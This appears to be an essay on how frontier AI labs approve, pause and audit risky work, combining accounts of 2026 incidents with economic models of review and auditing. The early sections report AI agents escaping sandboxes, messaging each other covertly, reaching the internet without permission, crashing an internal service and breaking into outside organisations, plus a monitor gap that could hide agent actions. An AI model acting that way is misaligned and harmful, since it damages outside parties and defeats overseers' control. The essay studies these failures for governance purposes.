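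| Late May | One team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders in charge of incident response apparently did not learn how serious this was |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over and crashed Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs |
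| 7 July | OpenAI had closed the known gaps | Cyber tests resumed |

Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed.

The advice of 27 June is the best-documented decision in the affair. Relatively junior staff apparently gave it, although OpenAI does not specify their rank, and the word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who that was or whether they heard about the problem. It is also unclear who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. By then the company knew that agents had gained administrator access to one of its systems, which seems to justify asking an executive.

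Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, and did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI partly agrees. Its technical report concedes that early signals "could" have led to a faster response, while its blog post of the same day says "should", which comes closer to admitting that somebody made the wrong decision.

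Independent investigators have not filled these gaps. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period covers the attack but not the advice of 27 June or the warnings in May. Not For Private Gain adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the SSC about the earlier escapes.

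OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must report a problem upwards, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, isolating systems and notifying outsiders. These promises are probably the best evidence about the old arrangement, because a company with clear rules on these points would have had little reason to make them.

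### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI needed several days to stop all its agents after it learned what they had done. It began to shut down ExploitGym on 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. They stopped training and running the responsible model and its derivatives on 25 July, then discovered another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July. Records show that responders carried out some of the first emergency measures and that teams reported regularly to executives, but not who gave the order to stop training.

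The broader August pause came next, lasting two weeks for reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models and longer for its largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any of its development over safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety work.

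OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for the pause, but it uses "we" throughout and names no decision-maker. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters, so senior research leaders probably took part in the decision. OpenAI has said its Safety Advisory Group and the SSC reviewed its response to the incident, but nothing public appears to show that directors ordered the pause.

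Astra also tested a promise in OpenAI's framework. The company last revised the framework in April 2025, when it had not yet set out safeguards for Critical models but planned to do so before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework also commits OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches it. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical a few days later, without having updated the framework.

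Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that the protection matters more than the document, and that it had isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to tools and strengthened the security of its weights. These measures may well have been good enough. But if a company sets its standard during a pause, the people deciding how much protection is enough are also waiting to resume work. If they had set the standard a year earlier, they would at least not have known how much it would delay them.

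The second pause began on 20 September, after another research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

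OpenAI used the 11 days to attack its own defences. Teams of agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had used. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing as part of OpenAI's new approach.

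This gave OpenAI a much better reason to resume than it had in July, when it repaired the faults it knew about and carried on. The public still has to rely largely on the company's word. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a trial review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes. The company had also promised in August to clarify who could approve a restart, but it does not appear to have disclosed who approved this one.

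### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

OpenAI's rules are clearest for release decisions like this one, but it is not publicly known who decided the outcome. Altman may have accepted a recommendation to wait, or the SSC may have insisted on waiting.

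Whoever made the decision, OpenAI held back a finished product because of test results, before customers had used it. But it did so about a week after pausing its training for the second time in three months, when another incident would have been very embarrassing. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act when it was under less pressure. Shelving the release also did not by itself prevent staff from using the model.

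### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic had a similar failure. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, it announced that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents had to escape from a sandbox first, but according to Not For Private Gain, Anthropic had accidentally left the Claude models in an environment without one.

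As at OpenAI, the models were running without the monitoring and classifiers that protect the public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged this. Because two competitors made the same choice, it looks more like a common industry practice than one engineer's mistake. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that running models with their cyber safeguards off may have been a factor in some of the recent incidents, but he did not say which.

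Anthropic's policy is unclear on whether a cybersecurity test is one of the "relevant" decisions that the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve, so outsiders cannot tell whether somebody broke a rule or the tests needed no senior approval. Anthropic does not appear to have named the person who approved them.

In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company had clarified in April that it could pause development whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if its policy did not call for one. This gives executives plenty of freedom to be careful, but it also means that outsiders cannot use the policy to predict when Anthropic will stop or to show that it should have stopped earlier.

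### Who stopped what, and when

| Decision to stop | Who decided, as far as is known | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays its open model, July 2025 | Announced by the chief executive | Before |
| OpenAI delays two releases, by May 2026 | Requested by the SSC, a board committee | Apparently before |
| OpenAI withdraws its long-task model, 2026 | Unclear | After the model evaded a safeguard |
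| OpenAI stops ExploitGym, July 2026 | Probably incident responders, with executives informed | After |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks, August 2026 | Unclear, probably senior leaders | After, with new evidence about Astra as a second reason |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, by August 2026 | Unclear | After |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, September 2026 | Unclear | After the model reached the internet |
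| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | Before |

These cases are fairly encouraging. OpenAI has twice interrupted its most important training for safety, and says the first pause caused significant costs and delays. Before 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that a leading developer would ever do this. OpenAI's directors also delayed two releases, apparently without conflict. People inside these companies clearly can stop training and releases, even when a competitor might benefit.

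On a less hopeful reading, the companies usually acted too late. All the stops that clearly came before any harm involved releases, and OpenAI's rules require someone to make a decision before a model is released. The other stops involved research or internal use, and the companies mostly made them after a model had defeated a safeguard or attacked someone. One partial exception is OpenAI's extra caution over Astra in August, which was based on test evidence as well as the break-in. Another is the six-week delay to initial training that Anthropic announced in December and described as independent of any incident.

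The second reading fits the evidence better, although it does not show that companies care only about releases. A release has an obvious starting point, so it is easy to require a review first. Research consists of thousands of small steps, and on 27 June 2026 an on-call team had to recognise that one ordinary-looking test run had become an emergency. Someone at the company probably had the authority to stop the run, but the warning does not seem to have reached them.

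### Quiet successes and undiscovered breaches

Known cases are a poor guide to how often approval rules work, because outsiders usually don't hear about it when a reviewer persuades a team to drop a dangerous experiment. The public knows about the SSC's two formal delays only because Musk sued OpenAI and Kolter had to testify. Other committees may have had similar successes that never became public.

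Breaches can also remain hidden. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Many of these incidents might never have been discovered without that review. A company that searches harder will find more failures and may look worse than one that doesn't search.

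An invented example shows how misleading the visible cases can be. Two companies each receive 50 dangerous proposals in a year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that reviewers quietly stop | 40 | 5 |
| Proposals that go ahead | 10 | 45 |
| Breaches that become public | 5 | 5 |

Companies A and B each have five public failures, but A's reviewers stopped 80 per cent of the dangerous proposals and B's stopped 10 per cent. B looks no worse because it detects only one in nine of its breaches, while A detects half.

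The bias works in both directions, so the true record could be better or worse than the known one. Companies have reasons to publicise a responsible-looking pause, and journalists have reasons to pursue a scandal. The cases do show that executives can tell directors about approvals that do not exist, and that staff can see an agent misbehaving and let it continue. To estimate how common such failures are, somebody would need to know how many proposals reviewers saw and refused, and to examine a sample of the decisions that nobody had complained about.

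## When is approval needed first, and when is a later check enough?

A company can require approval before each of its few releases, but not before every small research decision. It needs a way to choose which decisions need approval first and which can go ahead and be checked later. Economists worked on this problem long before frontier models existed, mostly in the context of investment projects and industrial accidents.

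### Two reviewers in a row

Reviewers sometimes approve bad proposals and sometimes reject good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argue that an organisation's structure affects how these mistakes combine. They compare two extremes: a hierarchy, where a proposal needs one approval after another, and a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve a proposal, even if another has rejected it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

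Suppose a reviewer at an AI company passes 90 per cent of good changes and 30 per cent of bad ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must agree, 81 per cent of good changes pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 9 per cent of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). Out of 10,000 changes, of which 5 per cent are bad, the results are:

| Arrangement | Good changes that pass (of 9,500) | Bad changes that pass (of 500) |
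|---|---|---|
| No review | 9,500 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 8,550 | 150 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 7,695 | 45 |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 9,405 | 255 |

A company may end up with the last arrangement by accident, if a team that one manager turns down can simply ask another.

The second reviewer in a hierarchy stops another 105 bad changes and another 855 good ones. Let L be the loss from a bad change, B the benefit of a good one and c the cost of delay per proposal. Averaged over all the proposals, the second reviewer is worth having when

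0.0105 × L > 0.0855 × B + c

If delay costs nothing, a second reviewer is worth adding only when the loss from a bad change (L) is at least about eight times the benefit of a good one (B). If a good change is worth $10,000 and delay costs $500 per proposal, a bad change must cost at least about $129,000 to justify the second reviewer.

Each additional reviewer is harder to justify, because fewer bad changes are left to stop but the reviewer still rejects a tenth of the remaining good ones. Ignoring delay, the first reviewer is worth adding when L is more than 2.7 times B, the second at 8.1 times and the third at about 24 times. The share of bad changes matters just as much. If only 1 per cent were bad, L would have to be about 42 times B to justify the second reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the same gains against the cost of evaluation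 to find the best size for each kind of organisation and how much agreement a committee should require.

Some evidence suggests that structure has these effects in practice. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance*, analysed more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds and found that a fund's decision-making structure affected both kinds of error. But a fund manager who misses a good share can usually buy another, and a bad share rarely hurts anyone except the investors.

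The calculation also assumes that every good change a reviewer rejects is lost forever. If the team can answer the objection and resubmit the change a week later, the company loses only a week's benefit, and a much smaller L is enough to justify the second reviewer.

### Reviewers who rely on the same report

The second reviewer is this useful only if the two judge independently. Suppose 20 per cent of bad changes have a flaw that the test report leaves out, and both reviewers rely on that report. They will both pass all of these. If each reviewer also passes one in eight of the other bad changes, a single reviewer still passes 30 per cent overall, but the two together pass 21 per cent, instead of the 9 per cent they would pass if they judged independently. L then has to be about 20 times B to justify the second reviewer.

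Even ten readers of that report would pass at least those 20 per cent, so the company would do better to let the second reviewer run a different test.

Reviewers may also read less carefully when they know that somebody else will review the proposal. If each of two reviewers passes 55 per cent of bad changes instead of 30 per cent, the pair passes about 30 per cent. That is no better than one careful reviewer, and approval takes longer.

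### Formal and real authority

A board can have the right to make a decision without having much control over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their example, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

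In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. They have partly different preferences.

1. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best.
2. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly.
3. If neither finds out, nothing happens.

Suppose the boss finds out 20 per cent of the time and the subordinate 70 per cent, independently. The boss has formal authority in every case but really decides in 20 per cent of them, while the subordinate really decides in 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7).

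A board that sees only the chief executive's summary is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, and will usually approve whatever the chief executive has approved. In the two-reviewer example, 30 per cent of bad changes would still pass, and the company would also have to wait for the board to meet. Aghion and Tirole find that bosses are more likely to rubber-stamp a decision when it is urgent or when they supervise too many people. Directors who first hear of a model in the week of its launch are therefore poorly placed to refuse it, whatever their formal powers.

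An uninformed boss can still guard against a harmful project. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm the boss and suppose that she can verify any evidence the subordinate gives her. She can then refuse to approve anything until he proves that his proposal is not the harmful one, even if she doesn't know which of the other projects is best. Helen Toner did something like this when she asked for the documents behind the claimed GPT-4 approvals. Directors can use test records and a written dissent in this way, but not a summary they can't check.

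In the model, keeping decisions at the top also gives a subordinate less reason to investigate, because he expects to be overruled. If the boss decides, his gain from finding out is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the chance that she finds out too. If she delegates the decision, his gain is proportional to 1 − βE, where β is the share of his benefit that he would still get from her favourite project. With E at 0.6 and β at 0.5, delegation raises his gain from 0.4 to 0.7, and the gain rises further when the boss responds by investigating less.

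So if a company sends every experiment to an executive for approval, its researchers may know less about their own experiments and tell the executive less. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ greatly from his boss's prefers to keep her ill-informed, because she is then less likely to overrule him.

This argument applies to choices where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast these with known wrongs such as embezzlement, where more checking makes people behave better. An AI company can therefore check very often whether its staff used an approved sandbox without discouraging anyone from thinking, but it should be more careful about second-guessing a researcher's choice of experiment.

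According to the theory, a boss should delegate decisions that matter little to her, or where she can trust the subordinate to want roughly what she wants. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, add that she should delegate more when proposals are expensive to investigate. Their result assumes that the two levels of management have similar preferences. A frontier training run is expensive to investigate, but that assumption is risky there because the run may greatly advance the careers of the people who propose it.

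Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise they call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts without approval, and the boss can examine the project later and stop it. Stopping it causes some loss, so she does so only if letting it continue would be worse. This keeps much of the subordinate's initiative, but it works only if the project can still be reversed when she examines it.

### When a penalty is too small or unlikely

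A later check can also deter carelessness, but only if the penalty is large enough and likely enough. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares rules that apply before an activity starts with liability for the harm it causes.

In Shavell's model, a firm can spend money on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would do harm h, society is best off when the firm minimises x + p(x) × h. But the firm can't pay more than its assets, y, and its victims sue successfully only with probability q. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller).

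Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, the firm has $10 billion, and the chance of a successful suit is 50 per cent. The firm then expects to pay $5 billion per accident. A precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the firm. If the precaution costs $200 million, the firm won't take it unless a rule requires it.

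Prior rules have the opposite weakness. The regulator knows less than each firm about that firm's risks, so in the model it sets one standard for all firms, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell finds that combining prior rules with liability is usually best. The standard can then be somewhat lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of liability makes the riskier firms do more than the standard requires. If the threat is too weak to do this, the standard should not be lowered. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) includes administrative costs in the comparison and argues that serious hazards to health and the environment are good candidates for direct rules.

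Frontier AI firms may well be unable to pay for the worst harm they could cause. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, gives this as one reason they underinvest in safety. It proposes making the companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what any one of them can pay, which would also give them a reason to watch each other. A post by the legal research organisation LawAI suggests punitive damages for near misses, where a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The post acknowledges that this fails if no near miss precedes the catastrophe.

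The problem is even worse inside a company. An engineer who causes $50 million of damage may lose a job that pays $500,000 a year, so each year out of work amounts to 1 per cent of the damage. The threat of dismissal therefore cannot make the engineer bear close to the full cost of a serious accident. It still helps to prevent carelessness with small sums, and a random audit makes that carelessness more likely to be noticed.

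Company approvals partly avoid the weakness of Shavell's prior rules, because a reviewer can look at each proposal instead of applying one standard to all of them. But they lack a strength of regulation, because the reviewer works for the company and may count only the losses the company would have to pay.

### A rule for choosing the control

The two-reviewer calculation can be adapted to compare approval with a later check. Assume that a reviewer recognises 70 per cent of bad changes whether the review comes before or after the change. Prior approval prevents the whole loss from those changes. A later check prevents only the share that the company can still repair, r, and only in the share of cases that somebody examines, a. With 5 per cent of changes bad, approval by one reviewer is better than a later check when

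0.035 × L × (1 − a × r) > 0.095 × B + c

The left side is the loss that only prior approval would prevent. The right side is the loss from wrongly rejecting good changes and from making every change wait. Neither side includes the wages of reviewers and auditors or any effect that the prospect of an audit has on behaviour.

In a random audit, a may be 0.1 or less. Notification brings a close to 1, because somebody hears of every decision, and it also raises r if the notice arrives early. But this works only if the recipient reads the notice and has the power to stop the action. The formula then gives a fairly simple rule:

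| Largest plausible loss | Can the company undo most of it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Usually doesn't matter | Later audit of a random sample |
| Large | Yes, if somebody acts quickly | Notification with a right to stop, or prior approval if waiting costs little |
| Large | No | Prior approval, even if waiting is expensive |

A loss is small if the team could cover it from its ordinary budget. The rule uses the largest plausible loss because a team's own experience can be misleading. Suppose 99 out of 100 bad changes cost $10,000 each and the other costs $100 million, so the average is about $1 million. A team that has made 60 bad changes has a better than even chance of never having seen the expensive kind, so it may honestly report that its mistakes cost $10,000 each. If nobody can say how large the loss might be, the company should treat it as large.

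Small decisions can also add up. In *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, Malenko (2011) studies a manager who wants to build an empire and knows more than headquarters about the available projects. Under certain conditions, headquarters does best to let the manager decide on all projects below a certain size, but make her pay for them from an account that it tops up over time. An AI company could similarly give each team a monthly allowance of compute for experiments that need no approval. Once a team had used up its allowance, it would have to ask before running more.

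Under the same rule, an emergency stop, such as one through OpenAI's Control Room, needs no approval.

### A small data fix

An engineer wants to remove duplicate documents from a training set before the next run. Suppose the fix is worth $5,000, a mistake would cost $10,000 to repair, and waiting for approval would cost $300. The company keeps the old data, so it could still avoid 90 per cent of the loss after finding a mistake. It audits one fix in ten. The left side of the formula comes to about $320 and the right side to $775. The engineer should go ahead without waiting for approval, and an auditor can check a sample of such fixes later.

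The result changes if the data feed a run that is already under way. At the earlier example's $2.4 million a day, a mistake that takes a week to find wastes $16.8 million of compute, which restoring the old file can't recover. The left side rises to $588,000, so a second engineer should approve the fix before it is made, which may take only an hour.

A fix should also count as small only if it could have little effect on the model. Removing duplicates from a known source carries less risk than adding a source or loosening a filter on dangerous material. The company should list the kinds of fix that qualify and send everything else to a reviewer, instead of letting each engineer judge whether a change is small.

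### Wider internal access

A research group wants to let 500 more employees use an unreleased model, with the same tools and monitoring as before. Suppose the wider access is worth $400,000, waiting for approval would cost $20,000, and a bad outcome would cost $5 million. If the safety team is notified of every such change, it can withdraw access within minutes and avoid 80 per cent of that loss. The left side is $35,000 and the right side is $58,000, so notification is enough.

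Notification would not be enough if the safety team were too busy to read the notices. If the team read only one in five, the left side would rise to $147,000, and the company should require approval instead. A company that relies on notification therefore needs to measure how many notices someone reads.

The same request needs approval first if it would also connect the model to the live internet, because withdrawing access later would not undo the messages the model had already sent or its entry into other computers. If the company could then avoid only 20 per cent of the loss, the left side would be $140,000, even if the loss were no larger than before. The loss would almost certainly be larger, because the people harmed might now be outside the company.

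### Releasing model weights

A company cannot recall published weights, so r is zero. Suppose the release is worth $200 million and a month of further review costs $20 million. Prior approval is then worthwhile if a bad release would cause more than about $1.1 billion of harm. A model that could seriously help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon could easily cause more than that. If the reviewers are wrong to refuse, the company can still publish the weights a month later. OpenAI released its open model in 2025 after delaying it for further tests.

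The company may reach a different result if it counts only what it expects to pay. Shavell's firm, for example, has $10 billion in assets and could cause $100 billion in harm. Published weights spread quickly and anyone can modify them, so victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used. If they can hold the firm responsible in only one case in 20, it expects to pay $500 million for a bad release. The left side of the formula is then $17.5 million and the right side is $39 million, so the firm would save money by skipping the review. The left side is $3.5 billion when the full harm is counted.

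An executive responsible only for the company's finances could therefore reject a clearly worthwhile review. At least one of the people who must approve the release should have no financial stake in it and a duty to consider harm to outsiders. That person should also see the test results directly and be able to order another test, because a second approval based on the executive's summary would add very little.

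## How do random audits work, and how many are enough?

Randomly auditing small changes detects breaches, so the company can repair the damage and learn how often people break the rules. It also deters breaches, because anyone tempted to break a rule knows that the change may be checked later. The chance of detection depends largely on the sample size. Deterrence is harder to predict, since it also depends on what people gain from a breach, what happens to those who get caught, and whether staff believe the audits will take place.

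### When a breach stops being worthwhile

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, who treated the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment as things society can choose. In this approach, people break a rule if they expect to gain more than they lose. For an audit, a breach is not worthwhile if

p × d × F ≥ g

Here p is the chance that the audit picks the change, d is the chance that the auditor then recognises the breach, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the breach.

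Suppose a company audits 5 per cent of changes, its auditors recognise 70 per cent of breaches, and an engineer who gets caught loses $80,000 in pay before finding another job. The expected penalty is $2,800 (0.05 × 0.7 × 80,000). That outweighs a $2,000 gain from skipping a test, but not a $10,000 bonus for finishing the project on time. To deter the engineer from skipping the test for the bonus, the company would have to audit about 18 per cent of changes.

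The developer could also raise the penalty. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that fighting crime costs money too, so in Becker's theory there is an optimal amount of crime at which society's total loss is smallest. Using fewer audits and harsher penalties would save on auditors' time, but this works less well inside a company, where dismissal is usually the worst penalty available. An auditor may also hesitate to end a colleague's career over a skipped test, so a harsher penalty can lower d and leave the expected penalty about the same.

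The condition also assumes that people calculate whether a breach is worth it. Many breaches are honest mistakes that gain them nothing, and the prospect of an audit prevents those only if it makes people more careful.

Deterrence depends on the chance of an audit as the engineer sees it. If auditors always check the changes made on the last working day of the month, they may still cover 5 per cent of all changes, but the chance of an audit is 100 per cent on that day and zero on every other, so anyone planning a breach avoids that day. Random selection keeps the chance at 5 per cent for everyone.

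Two well-known economics papers examine when to inspect. Robert Townsend (1979) studied a lender who must pay to find out how a borrower's business has done. If the lender has to follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like ordinary debt, where the borrower owes a set amount and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. Townsend also noticed that inspecting at random could do better. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) showed more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, the best policy is to audit with some probability below 100 per cent, because a sufficient chance of an audit keeps people honest and costs less than always auditing. In their model, the best policy also rewards people whom an audit finds to have been honest. An AI company could do this by letting teams with clean audits use more compute without approval.

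Both papers assume that the inspector sticks to the plan, which is hard to do when the plan is working. If the threat of an audit prevents nearly all breaches, the auditors find nothing month after month, and an executive looking for savings will be tempted to cut the programme. Staff will notice the cut, and audits will no longer deter them. The board should therefore set the audit rate in advance and allow no cuts without its consent.

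### Ten breaches among 2,000 changes

Suppose research staff make 2,000 small changes a month without senior approval, and ten of them break a rule. If the company audits 5 per cent of the changes, each breach has a 95 per cent chance of escaping. All ten escape with a probability of about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), so the audit finds at least one about 40 per cent of the time. With k breaches, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

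1 − (1 − p × d)ᵏ

| Share audited | Changes audited | Chance of finding at least one breach, if auditors recognise them all | The same, if they recognise 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40% | 30% |
| 10% | 200 | 65% | 52% |
| 20% | 400 | 89% | 78% |
| 26% | 520 | 95% | 87% |
| 37% | 740 | 99% | 95% |

Better auditors can raise the chance of finding a breach as much as more audits can. For a 95 per cent chance, the company needs 520 audits a month if its auditors catch every breach they review, and 740 if they miss three in ten.

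Whether auditing 5 per cent of decisions is enough depends on how quickly the company needs to discover that staff are breaking the rules. If staff commit ten breaches every month and auditors recognise every breach they review, a random 5 per cent audit has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within six months. That may be fast enough for sloppy record-keeping, but it is much too slow if each breach gives a model a new route to the internet.

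A clean result from a small sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 3 per cent of changes broke a rule, or 60 a month, a random sample of 100 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. Finding no breaches in 100 changes is therefore good evidence that there were fewer than 60, but weak evidence that there were fewer than ten. To be equally confident that there were fewer than ten, auditors would need a clean sample of about 520. Directors who hear that an audit found no breaches should ask how many changes the auditors examined.

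Sampling is least useful against a single grave breach. An audit of 5 per cent of changes has only a 5 per cent chance of catching it, and an audit of half would still miss it half the time. The company should therefore review every change in its most dangerous class. If that class contains 40 changes a month, this adds at most 40 reviews, which is far less work than auditing half of all 2,000 changes. If a change could do irreversible damage, the company has to review it before making it.

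All these figures assume that the auditors draw from a complete list. If an engineer makes a change without recording it, no sample of the records, however large, can include it. Software should therefore record changes automatically. Auditors can also occasionally work backwards, picking a setting on a live system and looking for the record of who changed it. If the setting differs from last month's and has no matching record, that counts as an audit finding.

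### Auditing risky changes more often

The company can catch many more breaches with 100 audits if it knows where breaches are likely. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 changes are high-risk because they affect network settings, data filters or the tools a model can use, and these contain six of the ten breaches. The other four breaches are among the remaining 1,800 changes. The table compares three ways of dividing the audits, again assuming that auditors recognise every breach they see.

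| Division of 100 audits | Chance of finding at least one, with six high-risk breaches | Chance if all ten are among ordinary changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 high-risk, 90 ordinary (5% of each) | 40% | 40% |
| 50 high-risk, 50 ordinary | 84% | 25% |
| 80 high-risk, 20 ordinary | 96% | 11% |

With 80 audits on the high-risk changes, the company more than doubles its chance of finding a breach at no extra cost. But the last column shows what happens if it misjudges where the risk is, or if staff learn to avoid the high-risk class. They could describe a new network route as routine maintenance, for example, much as the Czech and Hungarian officials adjusted their contract estimates. The even split seems a sensible compromise until the company has its own audit results.

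Deterrence changes in the same way. With the earlier penalty of $80,000 and auditors who recognise 70 per cent of breaches, the even split deters high-risk breaches that would gain someone up to $14,000, compared with $2,800 when the company audits everything equally. For ordinary changes, the threshold falls to about $1,600, which is worthwhile if breaches there do little harm. Auditing every change at the same 5 per cent rate may deter nobody who has a $10,000 bonus at stake, but concentrating the same 100 audits on about 550 changes would be enough to deter such people from breaches on those changes.

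Unequal sampling makes it harder to estimate the total number of breaches. When auditors check 80 of 200 high-risk changes, each breach they find represents 2.5 breaches in that group. When they check 20 of 1,800 ordinary changes, each breach they find represents 90. Two high-risk findings and one ordinary finding would give an estimate of 95 breaches, 90 of which come from the single ordinary finding. A company that mainly wants to know how common breaches are should sample more evenly than one that mainly wants to catch them.

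### Missing gravel in Indonesia

In an experiment on village roads in Indonesia, the threat of an audit reduced theft substantially, although much of the money still went missing. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with public money. A typical project cost about $8,900. Before construction began, randomly chosen villages were told that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them. The rest faced the usual audit probability of about 4 per cent.

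Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. Once the roads were finished, his engineers dug ten holes at random places in each and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Because some sand always blows away or sinks into the ground, Olken built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any. He then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent.

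About 28 per cent of the spending was missing in villages without the audit threat, compared with about 19 per cent in villages with it. Most versions of the analysis gave a reduction of eight or nine percentage points. One gave only 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after engineers had measured the roads, but there was no significant difference in the results. In the second group, nobody had corrected anything before the roads were measured, so the officials had behaved better because they expected a visit.

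Officials who were certain to face an audit still could not account for a fifth of the money. In the deterrence condition, p was 1, but d and F were small. The auditors found at least one problem in 90 per cent of villages, mostly with paperwork. Half the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The audits had their greatest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that only about 6 per cent went missing in those villages.

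Some of the misconduct may also have moved into hiring. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. These are large increases, since only about 30 per cent of households had such work. Officials under scrutiny may instead have hired people they trusted to build a better road. Olken considers this possibility but leans towards favouritism, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He calls the evidence suggestive.

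Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. A fuller calculation, which includes the longer life of a better road, gave a net benefit of about $245 per village. Olken suspects that auditing 25 or 50 per cent of villages might have been even better value, because the first increase in the risk of an audit may deter the most. His experiment compared only 4 per cent with 100 per cent, so it can't confirm this.

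### Brazil's audit lotteries

Brazil has tested something closer to a random audit. Since 2003, the federal comptroller's office has drawn municipalities by lot in public, alongside the national lottery, and audited their use of federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*).

Once a municipality has been drawn, the office holds a second random draw to choose which of its projects to inspect, such as a new school or a purchase of medicine. Between 10 and 15 auditors then spend one or two weeks there. They can't add projects on their own initiative. If they find clear evidence of corruption elsewhere, they have to notify headquarters, which decides whether to order another inspection. These rules make it harder for auditors to target enemies or protect friends.

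Many municipalities were selected more than once, so Avis and colleagues could use the later rounds to compare municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. Chance had determined which municipalities were in each group. Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in those that auditors had visited before.

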